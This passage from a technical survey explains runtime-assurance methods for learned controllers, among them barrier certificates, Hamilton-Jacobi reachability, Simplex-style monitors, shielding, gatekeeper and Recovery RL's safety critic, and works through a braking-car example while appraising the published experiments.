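Here f gives the rate at which the state changes and u_b is the backup's command, so the product ∇h · f is the rate at which h changes under the backup. The function σ is strictly increasing, with σ(0) = 0. Well inside the set, σ(h) is large and h may fall. At h = 0 the σ term vanishes, so h cannot fall any further and no path crosses into the states where h is negative. (The proof also needs ∇h to be nonzero on that boundary.)

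The car's margin meets all three conditions if the car starts with enough room, since h stays constant under full braking.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) requires h ≥ 0 in every state outside the unsafe set. The braking margin fails this stricter condition at 24 m and 20 m/s, where the car has not crashed but h = −1. The condition works only if the unsafe set includes states from which a crash is unavoidable.

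Two methods can find the barrier function h. The first starts from the ellipsoid of a Lyapunov function and lets an optimizer expand it into other shapes, which requires polynomial equations of motion. Rounding can make the optimizer return wrong answers, so Yang and colleagues check each result with a separate theorem-proving program. The second method trains a small neural network as a candidate for h and checks the conditions with an exact solver. If the check fails, the solver's counterexample guides further training.

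### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates usually start from a backup that someone has already designed. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest possible set and the best backup together. It starts from a function ℓ(x) that measures how far the state is from failure, such as the distance d for the car. The value V(x, t) is the smallest ℓ that the system will meet between now and the end of a time horizon T, if the controller tries to keep ℓ large and a disturbance w tries to make it small. The standard equation for V, as *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) gives it, is

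min{ ∂V/∂t + max_u min_w ∇V · f(x, u, w), ℓ(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = ℓ(x).

- V(x, T) = ℓ(x) holds because, at the end of the horizon, the worst future distance is the present one. The computation starts there and works backward in time.
- ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes because the state moves. The controller picks the command u that makes it largest, and the disturbance then picks the w that makes it smallest.
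- ∂V/∂t is the change in V because less time remains. While the closest approach still lies ahead, the two changes cancel, since V already accounts for it.
- ℓ(x) − V(x, t) keeps V from exceeding the present distance. Without it, a path that went through the obstacle and came out the other side would count as safe.
- The outer minimum means that at least one of the two expressions is zero everywhere. Either the closest approach is still to come or it is happening now, in which case V = ℓ.

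In *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), V ≤ 0 means the disturbance can force the system into failure despite the controller's best effort, and V > 0 means the controller can keep the system a positive distance from failure. Other papers treat V = 0 as safe.

As the horizon grows, V can settle to a function that no longer depends on time. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) takes the safe set from this converged function. For the car, it is V = d − v²/(2a), the braking margin again. A command u changes this V at the rate −v − uv/a, which reaches its maximum, zero, under full braking. The other expression, ℓ − V, equals v²/(2a) and is never negative, so the equation holds. If an unknown slope could push the car toward the obstacle at up to 1 m/s², in the worst case only 7 m/s² of braking would remain. V would become d − v²/14, and the last safe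 distance to start braking from 20 m/s would increase from 25 m to 28.6 m.

*A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) notes that the states with V ≥ 0 form the viability kernel, so no certificate can be less conservative. The same computation gives the backup controller, which applies the command that maximizes ∇V · f.

### When the monitor checks only at intervals

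Each of these functions describes the state at one instant. As before, the simplest way to cover the time until the next check is to shrink the set, here by the most that h can fall in one interval. For the car, the reduction depends on the information the monitor has about the next command. The table gives the distance at which a monitor that checks every 0.1 s takes over, with braking at 8 m/s² and acceleration of at most 3 m/s².

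| Speed | Braking distance | Policy will hold speed | Worst command at this speed | One margin for all speeds up to 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.25 m | 7.25 m | 7.6 m | 10.4 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 27 m | 27.8 m | 29.1 m |
| 30 m/s | 56.25 m | 59.25 m | 60.4 m | 60.4 m |

A single margin is easy to compute, but it has to fit the fastest car, so it wastes the most room at low speed.

Mehmood and colleagues apply the shrinking to a barrier function. Their margin is the fastest rate at which h could fall in the current state, multiplied by the interval between checks. At 20 m/s, full acceleration makes h fall at 27.5 m/s, so the margin is 2.75 m. But h actually falls 2.77 m, because the car also speeds up during the step. A car 27.76 m from the obstacle would pass the test and could be unrecoverable by about a centimeter at the next check. The error grows with the square of the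 interval, so it would be about 2 m if the monitor checked once a second.

Barrier-certificate Simplex, the design of Damare and colleagues, adds a bound on this error. It predicts the barrier's value one control period η ahead with a Taylor expansion,

ĥ = h + h′η + h″η²/2 + … + h⁽ⁿ⁾ηⁿ/n!

where the derivatives assume that the task policy's proposed command stays constant. The error is at most λ, the largest value of |h⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾|ηⁿ⁺¹/(n+1)! over all states within the system's operating limits. The backup takes over if ĥ − λ ≤ 0. It also takes over if the state could leave the operating limits within one period, since λ is valid only inside them. With one derivative (n = 1) and a policy that proposes full acceleration at 20 m/s, the predicted fall is 2.75 m and λ is 0.02 m, which gives the correct 2.77 m. If the policy proposes to hold speed, λ is zero and the takeover comes at 27 m.

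The proof's weak point is that it uses the value at the end of the period as a lower bound for the whole period. That is right if h falls steadily, as it does for the car, but if h dips below zero and rises again before the next check, the test can miss the dip. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Recoverability, Not Invariance* by bounding the second derivative. In terms of h, their prediction is a curve that bends downward, so if it is nonnegative at both ends of the interval, it is nonnegative in between.

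Yang and colleagues' solution is a monitor that computes all the states the system could reach during the next period. It checks that none is unsafe and that the system ends the period inside the barrier's boundary. Their method takes much more computation than evaluating a polynomial, but it also handles systems that jump between modes, which Damare and colleagues leave to future work.

### Acting freely until the boundary

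The safest command is usually a poor choice for the task. For example, a car that always followed the Hamilton-Jacobi controller would brake hard with the obstacle still 200 m away. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) describes the usual remedy, least restrictive control, in which the task policy acts freely and the safe controller takes over only when V is close to zero.

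The rule's threshold for "close to zero" has to allow for the checking interval, delays and model errors, and the value function does not supply that margin. The command also changes abruptly at the boundary, because the policy may arrive at 20 m/s without having slowed, and the car then goes from holding speed to full braking within one step.

A filter that enforces the barrier condition on the policy's own command is smoother than a switching monitor. With σ(h) = h (per second), the car at 20 m/s may not accelerate once it is 45 m away. It must brake at 4 m/s² or more at 35 m, and at 6 m/s² or more at 30 m. However, the filter starts to intervene 18 m before a switching monitor would have to.

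The rule also does not determine when the policy should get control back. In the braking example, the monitor took over with a margin of 1 m, which stays constant under full braking. Once the car slows below 10 m/s, holding speed for one step reduces the margin by less than 1 m. If the monitor repeated the test at each step, it would therefore return control to the policy for 0.1 s and then brake again.

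### The microgrid experiments

Damare and colleagues tested barrier-certificate Simplex on a simulated microgrid, a small power network with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. They used an industrial real-time simulator with a control period of 3.2 ms. The safety constraint required the solar inverter's voltage to stay within 3% of 0.48 kV. The backup was a conventional droop controller, which adjusts voltage in proportion to the power the inverter delivers. The task policy was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, with a large penalty whenever its command triggered the switching condition. The barriers for three configurations of the microgrid were polynomials with 41, 67 and 92 terms, which the monitor could easily evaluate in each period.

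The first experiment tested whether the condition switched too early. The researchers replaced the neural network with a controller that kept raising the voltage, and ran it 100 times from random starting voltages within 1% of 0.48 kV. On average, the monitor switched to the backup controller after 127.4 steps, at 0.4921 kV. Without the monitor, the voltage would have crossed the 0.4944 kV limit after 130.2 steps. The monitor therefore switched about three steps, or 9 ms, before the violation. Even an ideal monitor must switch at least one step before the violation, so at most about two of those steps were unnecessary. This is a good result, but the experiment covered only one simple type of failure in one configuration.

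Switching is only worthwhile if the task policy outperforms the backup, as the neural network did here. Over 100 starts in the solar-only configuration, it brought the voltage to within 0.001 kV of its target in 67.5 ms on average, compared with 102.3 ms for the droop controller. Results were similar in the other two configurations, and the monitor did not intervene in any of these runs.

The researchers searched 100,000 starting states for ones in which small changes made the network propose a dangerous command, and found 8, 6 and 5 in the three configurations. The network alone violated the voltage limit from all 19 states, while the system with the monitor violated it from none.

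The guarantee depends on a simplified model of the microgrid, which the researchers compared with the simulator over 100 runs per configuration. The voltages differed by 0.04% to 0.12% on average and by at most 0.21%. These differences are smaller than the 0.46% margin left at the takeover in the first experiment, but the proof doesn't account for them or for noise. The researchers also kept the battery either charging or discharging throughout each run, because the two modes follow different equations.

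### The cost of computing the set, and the cost of a small one

The standard way to solve the Hamilton-Jacobi equation is to store V at the points of a grid over the state space. With 100 points per variable, a grid over the car's distance and speed has 10,000 values. A quadrotor has 12 state variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate, so its grid would have 10²⁴ values. Even on a very coarse grid with 10 points per variable, one copy of V takes 8 terabytes at 8 bytes per value. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) therefore builds on DeepReach, which trains a neural network to approximate V.

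An ellipsoid for the same quadrotor needs only 78 numbers, the distinct entries of a symmetric 12 × 12 matrix. A polynomial barrier of degree four has up to 1,820 terms. A monitor can still evaluate them quickly, but finding their coefficients is harder.

These functions require less computation but give smaller recoverable sets. Actuator limits shrink the sets further, since a backup that needs more torque than the motors can supply gives no guarantee. *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2022) considers a spacecraft that must keep its line of sight within a fixed angle of a given direction. Torque limits and disturbances made a large invariant set hard to compute, so the one they could certify was conservative. Their method lets the spacecraft leave this set whenever a prediction made during operation shows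 that the backup can return it there safely.

A recoverable set can also be too small for reasons that extra computing time doesn't fix. Yang and colleagues point out that when a method encloses all reachable states in simple shapes, the enclosures usually grow looser as the horizon lengthens. Because a recoverable set has no time limit, this looseness can keep the calculation from ever finishing. If it does finish, the set may leave out many recoverable states, causing the monitor to take over unnecessarily.

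### Certifying recovery instead of invariance

Control barrier functions and similar methods certify that the system never leaves a set while its deployed controller runs. Berrueta and colleagues object that this requires a model that is accurate at the edge of the set, where tires slide and data are scarce. They propose certifying only that a trusted recovery mode can bring the robot back.

Sha's Simplex already worked this way, and Berrueta and colleagues say they share its premise. They add a measure of how well recovery works. The recovery mode follows a reference path, such as a cautious line around a racetrack. Offline, they verify that it shrinks the distance L between the robot and that path at least as fast as e^(−γt), for some rate γ. L is weighted and also counts differences in speed and other variables. All states with L ≤ r form a tube around the path. If every state in the tube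 is safe and the recovery commands are feasible there, a switch anywhere inside it succeeds. The monitor only has to compute L and compare it with r.

Unlike a plain membership test, a rate also shows how much disturbance the backup can take. At the edge of the tube, recovery reduces the distance at a rate of at least γr, so the robot stays inside as long as disturbances and model errors increase the distance no faster than γr.

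The claim that the deployed controller needs no model is too strong, because the monitor still needs a limit on what that controller can do in one interval, just as the car's monitor needed the 3 m/s² limit on acceleration. To guarantee safety until the next check, the test uses the current rate at which the controller changes the distance and a bound on how quickly that rate can change.

To reduce conservatism, one method starts with an ellipsoid and bends it step by step, accepting each new shape only after an offline check that it is still safe. In a test on a system with two state variables, for which the viability kernel could be calculated exactly, the final shape covered 82.9% of the kernel's area, more than twice the area of the first shape. Most of that gain came from choosing a better ellipse. The final shape was only 4.7% larger than the best certified ellipse in the system's original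 curved coordinates, which covers about 79% of the kernel. Bending may matter more for other systems, though this example does not show that.

They also flew a simulated quadrotor past an obstacle of uncertain size in 20 trials. Their method and a filter based on the same backup both reached the goal every time, in an average of 5.2 s and 6.7 s respectively. A standard control barrier function crashed in all 20 trials, but they had set it to avoid a ball of radius 0.30 m when every obstacle was at least twice that size. Its crashes show the effect of giving a filter the wrong obstacle and are little evidence about invariance. Their robustness proof did not cover the flights in which the wind exceeded the proof's limit, although the quadrotor never left the tube.

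Their most realistic test used a full-size racecar in the rain at up to 20 m/s. The task policy followed an aggressive line, and the tube allowed sideways deviations of up to 1.41 m from the cautious line. In 30 minutes the monitor switched to the cautious line eight times. The combined error in position and speed shrank each time, with the median falling from 0.38 to 0.04. In the one switch they describe in detail, the monitor scheduled the change 0.93 s before the predicted violation.

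Eight recoveries is a small sample, and there was no comparison run without them. The car must also have returned to the aggressive line between recoveries, but the method certifies only the switch to the cautious line. Berrueta and colleagues leave a certified condition for switching back as future work.

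## Triggers that predict the backup maneuver while the system runs

The ellipse in the last section made the monitor take over at 55 m when the car was moving at 20 m/s, but a simulation of the same backup controller, with braking capped at 8 m/s², shows that it can still stop the car from about 27 m. The ellipse also excluded a car 200 m away at 20 m/s. In simulation, the backup controller brings that car into the ellipse in about 2.1 s, and the ellipse guarantees safety from then on.

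A monitor can run such simulations while the car drives. It starts from the current state, applies the task policy for a short time and then the backup, and lets the policy act only if the whole path is safe and ends in an invariant set. Without that last condition, a path that is safe for the simulated 3 s may hit something at 3.1 s. For the car, the invariant set can be as simple as standing still with the brakes on. The monitor doesn't need to compute the whole recoverable set, only to check the state the car is about to enter.

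### Model predictive shielding

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, developed this check for robots that learn a task policy in a simulator and then work among obstacles whose positions nobody knows in advance. To verify such a robot before deployment, engineers would have to treat the obstacle positions as extra state variables, and the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of variables. A run-time check involves only the obstacles present.

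At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It simulates one step of the task policy from the current state.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup, examining up to N states.
3. If the path reaches the invariant set without leaving the safe set, the policy's command goes through.
4. If the path leaves the safe set first, or if N states pass without a result, the backup acts.

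If the car is 27 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, one more step at that speed leaves 25 m. The simulated brakes then stop the car in 25 steps, using all 25 m, so the policy keeps control. If the car is 26 m away, the simulation ends in a collision and the backup takes over. The simulation gives the same answers as the braking rule without requiring anyone to derive it.

With N = 20, the simulation includes only 19 braking steps, which can stop the car from at most 15.2 m/s, so at any higher speed the monitor would take over even on an empty road. The check also counts as failed if it runs out of time, so a slow computer causes false takeovers instead of collisions.

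The safety proof is the same induction argument, for a robot that starts in the invariant set. Bastani divides the backup into a recovery policy, which drives the robot toward a resting state, and an equilibrium policy, which holds it there. The main practical benefit is that only the equilibrium policy needs a proof in advance. The recovery policy can be a neural network because the simulation checks it before every use, and a poor one only causes more takeovers. For unstable resting states, such as a pole balanced upright on a cart, the equilibrium policy is a linear feedback controller, and Bastani computes a region in which it provably keeps the pole up.

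In Bastani's test, a neural network had to move a cart to the right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians of upright. It trained on runs of 200 steps and never broke the limit at that length, so shielding only slowed the cart down. In runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states the network visited on its own were safe, but all of them were safe with shielding. A version of the shield without the recovery policy was also safe, but the cart barely moved because it could never leave the invariant set.

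The experiment assumed that the monitor's model was exact, so it doesn't show how the monitor performs with a wrong one. On the wet road from the first section, the simulation still passes at 27 m and the car still crashes. Each new simulation starts from the measured state, which corrects errors in position and speed. But measurements taken at constant speed don't show how well the car brakes, so the error appears only once the backup starts braking, too late to prevent the crash.

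### Searching for a later switch

Shielding tests only one switching time, the end of the next control interval. Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022), in *gatekeeper*, developed a method that tests many. A candidate path follows the task policy for a time T_S and then the backup for a fixed time T_B. The path is valid if it never leaves the safe set and ends in the invariant set. The algorithm, also called gatekeeper, finds the longest valid time with the policy in control:

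T_S* = max{ T_S in {0, Δt, 2Δt, …, T_H} : the candidate path is valid }

Here Δt is the control interval and T_H is the longest time the monitor searches. The monitor tries candidates from longest to shortest until one passes. If T_S* is positive, the policy acts. Otherwise, the backup does. The monitor can then count T_S* down over the following steps and search again only when it needs a new result.

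*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) proves that gatekeeper accepts every state that shielding accepts. If shielding accepts a state, the path that switches to the backup after Δt is valid. Gatekeeper includes Δt in its search, so the longest valid switching time it finds is at least Δt. That time is positive, so gatekeeper accepts the state too. Shielding can reject a state that gatekeeper accepts, because switching after Δt may lead to a crash when switching later would not.

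The two methods always agree for the car on the blocked road when the backup is full braking. If any continuation is safe, the car is still in the viability kernel one step later, and full braking is safe from every state in that kernel. The methods can differ only when the backup is worse than the best maneuver available.

Suppose the backup brakes at only 4 m/s², so it needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. The task policy from the earlier examples holds its speed until 35 m remain and then brakes at 6 m/s², which stops the car in time. At 51 m, shielding takes over because one more step would leave 49 m, less than the backup needs. In the same state, gatekeeper leaves the policy in control because it finds that the backup could still stop the car if it took over 3.1 s later, when the policy would have slowed the car to about 6 m/s. With a search limit of 3 s, gatekeeper would have found no valid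 later switch and would also have taken over.

The longer search leaves a period, from the next step until 3.1 s have passed, in which the backup cannot prevent a collision. If the policy fails to brake at 35 m and the backup takes over then, the car hits the obstacle at 11 m/s. The longer search relies on the monitor's prediction of the policy over several seconds, whereas shielding relies on the policy only for a single command, which the monitor already has. Relying on the prediction is harmless if the policy is a fixed function of the state and the model is exact, because the policy will then do what it did in the simulation. For a neural network that drives from camera images, the monitor would also have to predict the images. One remedy is to store the simulated commands and replay them if the policy departs from them.

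The prediction is easier when the task policy is a planner, since a planner already outputs a path for the next few seconds. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) places the gatekeeper algorithm between the planner and the controller. Gatekeeper certifies particular trajectories instead of a controller, which allows higher-performing backup maneuvers.

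### Why testing the backup causes needless takeovers

Shielding rejects a policy's command if the backup would not keep the system safe afterward, even if the policy would have kept it safe. Kim and colleagues call this "safety evaluation on backup". They measured its effect in simulation by comparing shielding and gatekeeper with the backup control barrier function.

This third method also simulates the backup, but uses the result to compute a margin, the smallest distance from any constraint along the backup's path. It then picks the command closest to the policy's that keeps this margin from shrinking too fast. It blends commands instead of switching, but the margin still assumes that the backup takes over immediately. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the policy wherever this filter leaves its command unchanged, except possibly at the edge of that region. Away from the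 edge, the filter lets the policy act unchanged for at least a short time, during which the system stays in states from which the backup works, so a switch at the end of that time is valid.

In one scenario, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s had to travel along a narrow hallway to a goal while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at 3 m/s. The backup drove the robot to shelter in a pocket in the side wall, or held it at the goal once it had arrived. In the other scenario, a car drove in a clear highway lane with another vehicle moving in the next lane. The backup moved the car to an empty lane on the far side of that vehicle. The table gives averages over five trials per scenario.

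| | Shielding | gatekeeper | Backup control barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway: policy's command unchanged | 55.3% | 87.5% | 28.8% |
| Hallway: reached the goal | No | Yes | No |
| Hallway: computing time per decision | 1.31 ms | 10.86 ms | 10.33 ms |
| Highway: policy's command unchanged | 67.5% | 100% | 60.8% |
| Highway: reached the goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Highway: computing time per decision | 2.64 ms | 3.63 ms | 27.90 ms |

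In the hallway, a robot heading for the goal reaches a point after which it cannot get back to the pocket before the obstacle arrives. It may still have time to reach the goal, but shielding does not test that path. With either shielding or the barrier function, the robot retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, it hid in the pocket while the obstacle first passed, then left because switching to the backup controller near the goal was valid.

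On the highway, the car cannot change lanes once the other vehicle is in the way, so shielding triggers the lane change while it is still possible, even though the car's own lane is clear. Before a switch, gatekeeper certified an average of 6 s of driving straight ahead, the longest time it searched.

Testing many switching times takes longer, but the tests are independent, so they can run in parallel. In the hallway, this cut the time per decision from 10.86 to 1.30 ms, about the same as for shielding.

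These figures show that the effect can be large, but they are weak evidence of how often it occurs. Five trials is a small sample, and the highway trials all used the same arrangement of obstacles. Panagou is an author of both gatekeeper and the comparison. In both scenarios, the backup is a poor alternative to carrying on, and a highway backup that stayed in its clear lane would probably have passed the shielding test too. The task policies were conventional controllers that the monitor could simulate accurately, so the trials did not test the main risk of the longer search, which is that the policy departs from its prediction.

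### Reachable sets in place of a single path

A simulation predicts one path, but the real car may follow another. In a simulation on a flat road, the car stops from 20 m/s in 2.5 s. On the unknown slope from the last section, it could still be moving at 2.5 m/s by then. A monitor that uses reachable sets checks every possible path and lets the policy act only if all of them stay safe and end in the invariant set.

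For years, enclosures of these reachable sets took too long to compute while the system was running. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) presented a method fast enough for Simplex. The longer version, *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016), combines calculations made in advance with a reachability check at run time. For an inverted pendulum with a limited actuator, the verified region was more than twice as large as with the earlier approach. The computation also ran on ARM processors and small AVR microcontrollers, which the paper describes as the first real-time demonstration of its kind on embedded hardware.

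For random disturbances, *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) replaces the enclosure with a tube estimated from sampled simulations. The guarantee then holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a Simplex design for autonomous vehicles that computes a short-horizon reachable set and switches to the backup controller if the set meets an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable set. If the set follows only the task policy, the switch can come too late. With a 1 s horizon, a car moving at 20 m/s detects an obstacle when it is 20 m away and hits it at about 9 m/s even with full braking.

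Looking further ahead does not solve the problem in general, because the path to an unavoidable failure can be longer than the extended horizon, as Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*. A long enough horizon does work for a car, but the trigger is then a time-to-collision threshold, with the usual limits.

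A reachable set that includes the backup protects against every model error within its assumed bounds but no others. To cover the wet road, the designer must assume the brakes may deliver only 5 m/s². The monitor then requires 40 m at 20 m/s, even when the road is dry.

### Proofs on demand

All the checks so far discard their results, so a car that drives the same route every day repeats the same calculations. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, keep the results instead. Before deployment, they compute a small recoverable region for the backup. When the task policy proposes a command that would leave this region, the monitor tries to enlarge it:

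1. It takes the states that the command could lead to and widens them slightly, so that the result will also cover similar states later.
2. It computes the states that the system could reach from there under the backup, one control cycle at a time.
3. If any of them violate the specification, the proof fails.
4. If all of them fall inside the known region, or inside sets already computed in this proof, the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely. The monitor then adds the new states to the region and lets the command through.
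5. If neither happens within a set number of cycles, the monitor treats the new states as unsafe.

When a proof fails, a repair procedure looks for a short sequence of commands that leads back to the proven region. In one example, a quantity x must stay between −3 and 8, and the task policy tries to keep it as high as possible. The region proven in advance runs from −1 to 2. When the policy tries to move to 4, the proof succeeds and the region grows to 4. At 6 the proof fails, because the backup would let x keep rising past 8. The repair procedure finds that two "down" commands bring x back to 4, and adds them to the backup. One more repair extends the region to the upper limit of 8.

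The region therefore grows where the policy goes, and fewer proofs are needed over time. When the computer is too slow to finish a proof in time, Maderbacher and colleagues suggest running the proof in the background or after the run. The backup acts in the meantime, and if the proof succeeds, the policy can keep control the next time it reaches those states.

Storing proofs prolongs the effect of a model error. If the monitor proves a region safe assuming dry-road braking, it keeps accepting states in that region when it rains, without checking them again. The designer has to discard or recompute the region whenever the model changes.

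### Checking a backup that nobody has verified

Shielding still needs an equilibrium policy with a proof. The group behind the distributed Simplex design removed that requirement too. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, treat both controllers as untrusted programs and verify only the monitor, which always holds a stored sequence of safe commands. Each step runs as follows:

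1. The task policy proposes a command.
2. The backup proposes a sequence of commands that starts with it.
3. The monitor simulates the sequence, or computes reachable sets if there are disturbances. It accepts the sequence only if the system stays safe forever, assuming that the last command repeats indefinitely.
4. An accepted sequence replaces the stored one. Otherwise the monitor keeps the old one.
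5. The system carries out the first command of the stored sequence and removes it from the list.

For the car at 27 m, the stored sequence is to hold speed for one step, brake for 25 steps and keep the brakes on. The car holds its speed, and at 25 m the policy again proposes to hold speed. No sequence that starts this way is safe, so the monitor rejects the proposal and the car carries out the next stored command and brakes. The car also follows the stored sequence if the backup program crashes, answers too late or proposes to accelerate.

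The safety theorem therefore requires only a correct monitor and a safe sequence at the start. It doesn't require every safe state to be recoverable, which Miller and colleagues list as a condition for the method's safety, because the monitor accepts only sequences that stay safe forever. That condition would be necessary if the monitor checked only the next few seconds.

A monitor that rejected everything would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem about when the task policy keeps control at every step. Each of the task policy's commands must leave some safe sequence available, the backup must find a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the monitor must recognize every safe sequence. Real backups and monitors will sometimes fail to do this, which causes false takeovers.

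In a simulated test, 15 F-16 aircraft had to cross a circle at the same time while staying 1,500 feet apart. Two collided when neural networks flew them without a monitor. With the monitor, all 15 crossed safely in a pattern like a roundabout. Aircraft cannot stop in midair, so a safe sequence cannot end in a stop as the car's does. It can end, for example, with all the aircraft flying in circles that do not intersect.

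The stored commands are fixed, so they don't change if the system drifts from its predicted path. This matters little for the car, since its last command is to keep braking. But a pole on a cart falls under any fixed sequence of commands once something nudges it, so a monitor that allows for disturbances would never accept such a sequence. Bastani's equilibrium policy uses the pole's measured angle to correct small errors, which makes it the better choice for the pole.

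### Learning when to switch

Miller and colleagues also show that a rule based on the recoverable set can be safe but switch to the backup unnecessarily, for the same reason as in Kim's hallway. In their example, the backup would fail from a certain state, but the task policy would leave that state safely. They instead train a rule to choose between the two controllers at each step. The rule receives a reward of 1 when it chooses the task policy and a large penalty in any unsafe state.

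The penalty has to be large enough that no amount of reward can outweigh it. Reinforcement learning multiplies later rewards by a discount factor γ per step, so the total reward can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), or 200 for the γ of 0.995 that they used. If a system has n states and the rule depends only on the current state, any failure must come within n steps, because otherwise the system has repeated a state and will loop safely forever. A penalty of

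−1 / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

therefore still outweighs all possible rewards after n steps of discounting. Every unsafe rule has a negative total, so if the best rule's total is zero or more, that rule is safe.

The formula becomes impractical for large systems. For the grid of 10,000 points over the car's distance and speed, the penalty would be about 10²⁴. Miller and colleagues replaced n with the length of a training run, up to 400 steps, which makes the penalty about 1,500. With this change, the theorem no longer covers failures after the run ends. The theorem also applies only to the best possible rule, which training may not find.

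In five simulated scenarios where vehicles follow a leader, they compared the learned rule with one that switches when a reachable set meets a forbidden region. The table gives the share of time the task policy was in control, averaged over 100 randomized runs.

| Scenario | Learned rule | Reachability rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| One follower, flat plane | 56.6% | 7.4% |
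| One follower, flat plane, with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| One follower, three dimensions, with obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four followers, with an obstacle | 46.8% | 53.8% |

Neither rule violated safety in these runs, though zero failures in 100 runs is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. The learned rule used the policy more in three scenarios and less in the other two, so training did not find the best rule everywhere. The comparison doesn't show how the learned rule would perform against gatekeeper. Outside cruise control, the reachability rule tested for unsafe states instead of unrecoverable ones, a kind of test that Miller and colleagues had shown to be unsafe in general.

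The learned rule is faster because it only evaluates a small neural network. With four followers, it decided in about 6 ms, compared with 876 ms for the reachability rule. It uses no model at run time, but it depends on the simulator in which it was trained. Training varied the vehicles' starting positions and speeds, but not how they respond to commands. If a real aircraft turned more slowly than the simulated one, the rule would still switch at times suited to the simulated one. A designer using reachable sets can correct for this by widening the assumed bounds, but the learned rule has to be retrained.

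## Triggers based on a learned estimate of failure risk

Miller and colleagues trained a network to decide when to switch controllers. Researchers more often train a safety critic that only estimates the risk of failure, and a monitor compares the estimate with a threshold to make that decision. Because a critic learns from records of past behavior, it also suits robots that steer by camera images or push objects.

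### Training a safety critic

Each training record holds a state s, a command a, the next state s′ and a flag c, which is 1 if s violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. The critic Q(s, a) estimates the discounted probability that the system fails after carrying out a in s. Every run ends at its first failure, so it contains at most one. The correct values satisfy a Bellman equation, which ties the value at one step to the value at the next:

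Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

E is the average over the possible next states and the commands a′ the policy might give there. A state that already violates a constraint has the value 1. In any other state, the value is γ times the average value one step later.

The network starts with arbitrary values. For each record, the training program computes the right-hand side from the network's current estimate for the next step, then adjusts the network so that Q(s, a) moves closer to the result. Only the recorded failures have a known value, so the risk estimates spread backward from them step by step. A command that leads to certain failure k steps later ends up with the value γ^k. For γ = 0.9, this is 0.9 when failure is one step away and 0.81 when it is two steps away.

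### Recovery RL's switching rule

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) used this estimate to decide when the backup controller takes over. Srinivasan and colleagues had already used a safety critic to constrain the training of a single policy and to reject its riskiest commands. Recovery RL adds a recovery policy, which serves as the backup controller and learns only to keep Q low. At each step the task policy proposes a command a. If Q(s, a) > ε, the robot carries out the recovery policy's command, and otherwise it carries out a. Unlike the car's brakes, the recovery policy comes with no proof that it works.

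The researchers trained the critic and the recovery policy on deliberate failures before running the task policy. In the navigation tasks, they drove the robot into the nearest obstacle. Without this step, the method did much worse. The task policy also had to learn which of its commands cause takeovers, so the researchers paired each outcome with the command the task policy had proposed, even when the recovery policy had acted. Without this relabeling, the robot rarely completed a task.

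They set γ and ε by trial, choosing for each task the pair that gave the best ratio of successes to constraint violations. The table gives their choices for the version whose recovery policy does not plan ahead. The last column is the largest k for which γ^k exceeds ε.

| Task | γ | Threshold ε | Steps before certain failure at which the takeover comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 |
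| Navigation 2 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 |
| Lifting a block out of a group | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 |
| The same, with a moving obstacle | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 |
| Maze from images | 0.65 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Surgical robot avoiding obstacles | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 |

The thresholds differ by a factor of seven but the lead times by only a factor of three, so a threshold is hard to interpret without its discount factor.

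On the block-lifting task, with γ fixed, the robot kept succeeding with few violations over a range of thresholds, while rival methods were more sensitive to the weight of their penalty for violations. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one task. In the navigation tasks, raising γ too far caused problems because high risk values spread over so much of the state space that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

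Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times in the physical experiment. The other methods used the γ and ε tuned for Recovery RL, although the researchers did tune those methods' penalty weights.

In the block-lifting task without the moving obstacle, the recovery policy was already in control in at least 95% of the remaining violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues take this as a sign that the critic detects danger and could be used to call a human instead. But they count late takeovers as errors of the recovery policy, and a human called too late could not help either. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not in control during any of the violations, so the critic had missed them all.

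### One number for probability and time

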